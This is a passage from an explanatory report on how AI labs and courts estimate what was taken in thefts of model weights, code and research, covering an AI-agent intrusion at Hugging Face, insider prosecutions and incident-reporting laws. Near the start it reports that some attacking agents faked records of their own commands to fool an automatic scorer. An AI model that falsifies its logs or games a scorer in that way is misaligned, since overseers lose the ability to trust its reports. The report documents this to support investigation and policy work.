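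In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked part of the record of its own commands. All the fakes the researchers found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers knew their automatic search had missed some cases, and they could not rule out subtler changes. Records from the intruder's side therefore need checking too. Comparing them with the victim's logs would help, because an agent that alters its own transcript does not change what Hugging Face's servers recorded.

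Most transcripts were also far too long to read, so the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which produced over a thousand pages. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The researchers mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They thought a person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Hugging Face had also used an AI model to read its logs, so its reconstruction may contain similar errors.

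OpenAI could remove non-public information from the review before publication. The researchers said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They also acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that this had influenced some drafting decisions, but they stood by the substance of the review.

### Intruders who describe their own access

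Security researchers who break into a company and then report it can also be a second source. They know what they opened and usually have no reason to hide it. One example is Hacktron AI's account of its access to OpenAI in July 2026, which extended to the main code repository.

The intruders' account is most useful if the company makes its own estimate before reading it. A lab that already knows the answer will easily find the matching log entries, but it will learn little about whether it would have found them otherwise. OpenAI thanked the researchers, but that does not show that it checked every system on their list. Security firms also gain customers from impressive break-ins, so the company should rely on its own logs to determine how far the intruders got.

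Researchers of this kind tend to stop once they have shown that they can get in. Their accounts are therefore much better evidence of what could be accessed than of what a thief would have copied.

### Insiders whose cases reached a court

Lawsuits and prosecutions mostly test something narrower than the size of the theft. They are still a good place to look for tested estimates, because courts can force people to hand over devices and answer questions under oath.

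Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project in 2016 and founded a company that Uber soon bought. In a 2017 lawsuit, the Google project, by then called Waymo, used download records and traces from his work laptop to allege that he had downloaded thousands of confidential files before leaving. Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, so no jury decided whether the allegation was true. A 2019 criminal indictment charged Levandowski with 33 counts. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to one, which concerned a single document about the project's progress, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

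The number fell from thousands of files to one document, although nobody had shown that the larger figure was wrong. Prosecutors need to prove only enough to convict, and a plea agreement reduces that further. The guilty plea therefore establishes only a legal lower bound on the loss.

Prosecutors alleged that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, stole more than 500 files in the indictment of March 2024 and more than 1,000 in a revised one of February 2025. Google learned in December 2023 that he had uploaded files to a personal account. He told the company that he wanted evidence of his work and signed a statement about deleting the material. Later that month, Google heard that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched older records of his network activity and found uploads going back to May 2022. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade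 secrets in January 2026.

The higher count depended on records more than a year and a half old. If Google had kept them for only 90 days, it would have found the December upload and none of the earlier ones. Ding's explanation would then have been much harder to challenge. The jury found that he stole trade secrets, but it did not have to agree on how many files he took.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former employee Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential material before taking a job at OpenAI and had admitted this in writing. A federal judge issued a temporary order against him the next month. Judges can grant such orders to prevent harm before the evidence is tested at trial, so this one did not settle what or how much he took.

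### What made the estimates better

The estimates improved most when investigators got records that the victim did not hold. OpenAI's records made it possible to replace Hugging Face's "several credentials" with a list of systems, much as Mixpanel's copy of the exported dataset had helped OpenAI in 2025. But outside parties have their own interests, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face had reason to describe the damage as limited. The matching credentials are more convincing than either company's general statements because both companies found them separately before they compared findings.

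Investigators can also check a reconstruction against seized devices when no one involved in the theft will cooperate. Prosecutors say Alfozan's computer held far more recordings than the device behind OpenAI's television could have made in three days.

Collecting evidence quickly also mattered. Hugging Face got its best evidence from a machine it did not own and could reach for only a few hours or days. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, one day after agents had gained administrator access that probably let them delete messages. The researchers found no sign that any agent had succeeded in deleting messages, but could not rule it out. A copy from 18 July would have left much less doubt.

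Before any theft, a lab can secure the right to its partners' records. It can also decide who may order a copy of a disk, so that logs don't expire while staff try to reach a lawyer outside working hours.

### Which thefts get tested

All of these cases reached a court, and prosecutors rarely charge an insider who left no traces. Reconstructions will therefore look more accurate in these cases than they would in general.

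An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 insiders steal files, of whom 40 are careless and 60 are careful. Investigators catch 80% of the careless thieves and 5% of the careful ones, which gives 32 and 3 cases. Suppose also that a close examination of the machines would recover 90% of what a careless thief took, but only 20% of what a careful one took. In the 35 cases that reach a court, the average share recovered is

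(32 × 90% + 3 × 20%) / 35 = 84%

If investigators could examine all 100 thefts in the same way, the average would be

(40 × 90% + 60 × 20%) / 100 = 48%

Someone who studied only the court cases would think that reconstructions find most of what goes missing, when they would find less than half.

The Hugging Face case is also unrepresentative, because few intruders keep a transcript of nearly everything they do, and fewer work for a company that later shares its findings with the victim. The agents did try to alter their records, but in the cases the METR researchers saw, their reasoning was always about fooling the automatic scorer, never people. An intelligence service would take more care and would not publish a report. Hugging Face's accuracy is therefore closer to the best a victim can hope for than to what a lab should expect after a theft by a capable state.

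## How certain must the estimate be, and what harm does it imply?

Even Hugging Face, which had better records than most victims have, could not fully determine what the agents took. How much the remaining doubt matters depends on how the estimate will be used, and people sometimes disagree about how to estimate a theft only because they are preparing for different audiences. A security team deciding whether to change a password can act on a small chance of theft. A regulator has to set a threshold and a deadline that work for every company, and a court needs named secrets and proof that a particular person took them.

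Suppose an engineer leaves a lab for a competitor. On his laptop, investigators find the remains of an archive that held 400 research memos, and a record of an upload of about the same size. They put the chance that the memos left at 95%. He could also open a checkpoint on a server with no read log. After going through the traffic records that survive, they put the chance that he copied it at 10%. The lab could use this evidence to make three statements:

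- The security team tells the board, "We are treating the checkpoint as stolen," and replaces every key that he could have found.
- The lab tells a regulator, "We suspect, but have not confirmed, that model weights left our control in May."
- The lab's lawyers tell a court, "He copied these 12 memos, which describe our method for cleaning training data," and don't mention the checkpoint.

All three statements can be honest. A 10% chance is well above the 2% threshold in the earlier cost example, so the security team is right to act. It is far too low for a US civil case, where the plaintiff must show that the theft was more likely than not, or for a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. But repeating one of the statements in the wrong setting can mislead people. A journalist who reads only the court papers, for example, might conclude that the weights are safe.

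### When a lab must report stolen weights

Three sets of reporting rules mention model weights: California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill 8828*, 2026), and the EU's rules for general-purpose models (European Commission, *Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025, safety chapter).

| Rule | What a lab must report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
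|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, that "results in death or bodily injury" | 15 days | "Discovering" the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours | Determining that it happened, or learning enough for a "reasonable belief" that it did |
| EU code of practice | "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights" | Five days | Becoming aware that the model was involved; a reasonable suspicion that it led to the breach is enough |

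In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring a confirmed theft. It does not define "discovering", but a lab that only suspects a theft could argue it hasn't discovered one. New York's standard is lower, because a lab can reasonably believe something it can't yet prove. The EU code has the lowest standard, suspicion "with reasonable likelihood". Nobody has attached a number to New York's standard or the EU's, so it is unclear whether the engineer's 10% would meet either.

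The state laws differ from the EU code much more over harm than over certainty. Even if the engineer certainly copied the checkpoint, neither state law's provision on weights requires the lab to report the theft if nobody has been hurt. And if the thief uses the model quietly, the lab may never learn that somebody was hurt, let alone connect the injury to the stolen checkpoint. These provisions therefore make reporting depend on evidence of harm, although investigators often can't establish even whether the weights were copied.

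The rule on catastrophic risks doesn't cover a person who copies a valuable model onto a drive. It covers more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, including intangible property, but only when the model itself does something, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a fall in the value of a company's shares also doesn't count as lost property.

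New York's earlier text would have required a developer to report theft of weights if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even without an injury, according to the National Law Review. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the narrower version on 27 March 2026, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Failing to report can cost a developer $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

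Illinois has since passed a similar law, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law gives developers 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that all three states define a reportable incident identically. They argue that labs should have to report the theft of a model even if it has caused no harm, because reporting is a small burden and governments want the information before people get hurt. They add that a company shouldn't have to know the answers before it reports, since the purpose of reporting is to find them.

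California's emergency office takes a narrower view of SB 53. One of its officials told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson said that the state never meant the law to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair reason to have some threshold, since an office that receives hundreds of trivial reports may miss the serious one, but a weak reason to leave out the theft of a leading model, which should be rare. OpenAI itself has called for a stronger SB 53.

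The EU code suits an unrecorded theft better. A lab's first report can give approximate dates and state what the lab doesn't yet know. The lab must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final version within 60 days of resolving it. It can therefore report a range in the first week and narrow it later.

The wording does not make clear whether the five-day deadline covers an employee who copies a model. The deadline applies when the "involvement" of a model led to the breach, which better describes a model that copies itself out, but the brackets in "(self-)exfiltration" suggest that the drafters meant to include both cases. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also notes that the code is voluntary. Companies nonetheless use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

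The American rules may change again. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would stop states from adding incident-reporting duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, described a version that would let stricter state laws stand. Under that version, a state could still require labs to report a theft before anyone was injured.

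None of these triggers mentions stolen research memos. In the engineer's case, the lab is almost sure it lost 400 memos, but the rules on weights don't require it to report that loss. The lab may have to tell the EU about a checkpoint, even though he probably never touched it.

### What a court asks for

A lab that sues in the US has to say what its secrets are. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies only if the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it. The lab then has to show that the defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used it. The lab can't claim everything an engineer could open, because much of that is public, trivial or already known to rivals. The missing logs may also help the defendant, who can argue that a lab that didn't record who read its secrets didn't take reasonable steps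 to protect them.

A lab that can't list the stolen files may still be able to sue, because the court wants a list of the lab's own secrets, which the lab can write without knowing what the thief took. In the engineer's case, the lab could name the 12 methods that matter most and then ask the court to order him to hand over his devices, which may show whether he has the methods.

California and federal law differ on when the list is due. Under California law, a plaintiff must identify its secrets with "reasonable particularity" before it can demand evidence about them from the defendant. In *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the federal act has no such rule. Under the federal act, a plaintiff can refine its list as evidence comes in, but the list usually has to be specific by the time a judge or jury decides whether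 the secrets are real. The same court warned plaintiffs in *InteliClear v. ETC Global Holdings* (2020) not to rely on catch-all phrases.

Courts also accept indirect evidence of copying, because thieves rarely leave direct evidence. If an engineer had access to an unusual method and his new employer adopts it two months after he arrives, a jury may infer that he brought it. The employer can rebut this with records showing that its own staff developed the method.

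A lab can sometimes get a court order before a full trial. A judge can act against threatened as well as actual misuse, and may order a defendant to return files or stay away from certain work, as happened for a time in xAI's case against Xuechen Li. But under the federal act, a judge can't bar someone from a job merely because of what they know, which limits what a lab can do about research results that its former staff remember.

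Destroyed evidence can help a plaintiff, though less than many people expect. In federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure deals with lost electronic data. A judge works through it in steps:

1. Did the person have a duty to keep the data because they expected a lawsuit?
2. Did they lose it by failing to take reasonable steps, and is there no other copy?
3. If the loss hurt the other side, the judge can order something to make up for it, such as paying for more forensic work.
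4. If the person meant to keep the data from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable to them, or can decide the whole case against them.

Carelessness is not enough for a judge to take the last step, which can effectively end a party's defence. A federal judge in California did this in 2020 to AllRide, a start-up that the self-driving car company WeRide had accused of stealing its code. AllRide had left its email system deleting old messages automatically after the judge ordered it to preserve evidence, and its people had wiped laptops.

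Even that presumption doesn't establish what the thief took. If the engineer wiped a drive the day after he got a letter from the lab's lawyers, a jury could presume that the drive held something damaging, but not that it held a file too large to fit on it. And a court's willingness to punish him is little evidence of where else he might have put a copy.

The rule also applies to the lab, which has to stop its own logs from expiring once it expects to sue. Otherwise, it may have to explain why evidence is missing.

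### From a copy to harm

A court that finds a theft still has to value it, usually by the owner's loss, the thief's gain or a reasonable licence fee. A list of the stolen files isn't enough to determine that value. Even a large theft may do little harm unless the copy reaches someone who can use it and wants to, and lets them do something they couldn't have done otherwise.

To use stolen weights, a thief needs enough hardware to run them. The 1-terabyte model in the earlier examples needs 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, and a 4-bit copy needs seven. That would stop most hobbyists, but a company or a government could easily buy or rent the chips. Serving the model to millions of customers would take far more. The thief also needs software that fits the model's design, so weights with an unusual architecture are more useful to someone who has also stolen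 the code.

The thief gets the model without many of its safeguards, because the controls a lab uses to screen requests, watch for misuse and close accounts run on the lab's own machines. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but whoever holds the weights can weaken those refusals with further training. The Hugging Face break-in gives some idea of how much the missing controls matter. As Arnold and Llerena note, OpenAI had turned off the filters that block high-risk cyber activity, and a stolen copy would lack those filters too.

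How long the theft matters depends on how soon anyone can get an equally good model for free. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anybody can download, were about four months behind closed ones. So a thief who takes a new model on the day of its release has about a four-month lead over open models. The lead would be about one month if the model were three months old, and about six if the thief took it two months before release.

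The four-month lag before open models catch up is an average, and it may be longer for particular skills. Four months can also be plenty of time for an attacker looking for weaknesses in other people's software, because the damage from an attack doesn't end when open models catch up. A rival lab might use the stolen model to help train its next one, which would extend the benefit. But a state whose companies are already close to the frontier gains much less than one whose companies are years behind.

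Estimates of harm also go out of date quickly, so a lab can't reuse its 2024 estimate for a model it trained in 2026. In 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said that the company's latest model would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands, and called the longer-term risk "really speculative". That was reasonable for the models of the time, but by November 2026 models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment.

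Stolen code may help an intruder get further into the lab's systems, because it can contain passwords and reveal weaknesses. The lab can remove much of that danger by changing the passwords and fixing the flaws. The code also helps a rival imitate the lab's training methods, and the lab can't undo that. A rival still needs chips, data and engineers who understand the code, so the same repository may be worth a great deal to a large competitor and almost nothing to a small one.

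A system prompt is usually less valuable, since a competitor can often get something close to it by questioning the chatbot. The exception is a prompt that explains how the lab screens dangerous requests, because it could help someone get around the screening. The theft of customers' prompt records may do little direct damage to the lab's business while exposing passwords and private conversations.

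The harm from stolen research results depends mainly on how much work they save a rival. Suppose a rival would need eight months to develop a method alone, but only three months to rebuild it from a stolen memo. The theft saves five months. If the lab was going to publish the method in four months, the rival could have spent three months rebuilding it from the publication and finished after seven, so the theft saves only four months.

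Results about what failed can be just as useful. If a rival had a 30% chance of spending $40 million on a method that the memo shows doesn't work, the memo saves it $12 million on average. The researchers who wrote the memos are best placed to guess these numbers, although they may overrate their own work.

### Why people at OpenAI disagreed about the 2023 intrusion

The 2023 theft of research details from OpenAI shows that people can agree on what a thief took and still draw different conclusions. The fullest account is a *New York Times* article based on two unnamed sources, which ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too*. According to the article, the hacker took the details from staff discussions and didn't reach the systems where the company built and kept its models.

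Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They decided against telling the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security, since they thought the hacker was acting privately and had "no known ties" to any foreign state. They didn't tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later said that it disagreed with his description of its security, and that it had dealt with the incident and told the board before he joined. So the board already knew about the theft, and his argument was about what it meant.

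They disagreed partly about facts. One was whether a capable state could get further than this hacker had. Even if the executives were right that he was a private individual, the weakness that let him in may let in an intelligence service too. Investigators could test how far a state could get by staging break-ins. It was also uncertain where the material went. A private individual can sell what he took or give it away, and "no known ties" is reassuring only to the extent that someone searched thoroughly for ties.

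Other differences were about values. The executives' reason for staying quiet implies that the company owed a warning only to its customers and partners. Someone who thinks a lab also owes the public a warning, because its technology may become dangerous, would disagree even if they knew everything about the theft. People also differ on how much to worry about unlikely disasters. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, said in 2024 that even unlikely scenarios deserve serious attention if their impact would be high. The article found little evidence at that time that AI was a significant national security risk.

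Security measures also have drawbacks, which people weigh differently. Policy researchers have said keeping foreign talent out of US projects could significantly slow the country's progress in AI. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and had to work out the risks that came with them.

The decision not to tell the public is easier to defend than the decision not to tell the FBI. A public announcement might have invited other attackers, and no customers needed to change a password. But the absence of customer data was no reason not to tell the FBI, which might have been able to check the belief that the hacker had no foreign backing. A private report would have taken some staff time and perhaps reduced the lab's control over the story, but that seems worth accepting if there was even a modest chance that the belief was wrong.

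The newer laws in California and New York would not have required the lab to report the breach. The hacker took no model weights and nobody was hurt, so the laws' provisions on weights would not have applied.

### Combining an uncertain copy with an uncertain use

The departing engineer's checkpoint can show how to turn these doubts into a range of harm. Let *q* be the chance that he copied it, *u* the chance that somebody uses the copy if he did, and *H* the harm if they do. The average harm is

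*q* × *u* × *H*

The table gives invented low, middle and high values for each of the three inputs. The last column shows how much the average harm changes when that input varies and the other two stay at their middle values.

| | Low | Middle | High | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q*, chance of a copy | 5% | 10% | 20% | $8 million to $32 million |
| *u*, chance that someone uses it | 20% | 40% | 80% | $8 million to $32 million |
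| *H*, harm if they do | $40 million | $400 million | $4 billion | $1.6 million to $160 million |

The average harm is $16 million with all three values in the middle, $0.4 million with all three low, and $640 million with all three high. The middle values give a 96% chance of no harm and a 4% chance of $400 million in harm, so the average is not a forecast.

Most of the range comes from *H*. Its low value is for a buyer who gets an ageing model and runs a cheap chatbot with it, while its high value is for criminals who use a new model for attacks before open models catch up. The choice of *H* also depends on value judgments, since a lab that counts only its own lost sales would choose a lower figure than a government that also counts the victims of those attacks.

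If investigators spend a month on the surviving logs and narrow *q* to between 8% and 12%, the highest estimate of harm is still 600 times the lowest. If the lab instead spends the month working out who could run the model and for how long it would be ahead, and narrows *H* to between $200 million and $800 million, the highest estimate is 64 times the lowest, so the month is better spent on narrowing *H*.

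The answer changes if investigators can rule out the copy altogether. Complete traffic records for a quiet server might let them do this, and the harm from that theft would then be zero whatever the estimates of *u* and *H*. It makes sense to look for such evidence first, and to estimate the harm once the remaining logs can only shift the odds a little.

Multiplying averages can make the lab underestimate the chance that stolen weights are used, because the thieves who are hardest to detect are often the best at using what they take. Suppose a search leaves a 1% chance that a careless thief copied the weights and an 8% chance that a skilled one did. If the careless thief would find a use for them 10% of the time and the skilled one 80% of the time, the chance that the weights were copied and will be used is 0.1% plus 6.4%, or 6.5%. Multiplying the total 9% chance of theft by the simple average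 of 10% and 80% would give only about 4%.

The 400 memos are a simpler case. The lab is already 95% sure that they left the lab, so proving it beyond doubt would raise its estimate of the average harm by only about a twentieth. Unless the lab needs that proof for court, its investigators would do better to ask the people who wrote the memos what a competitor could do with them.
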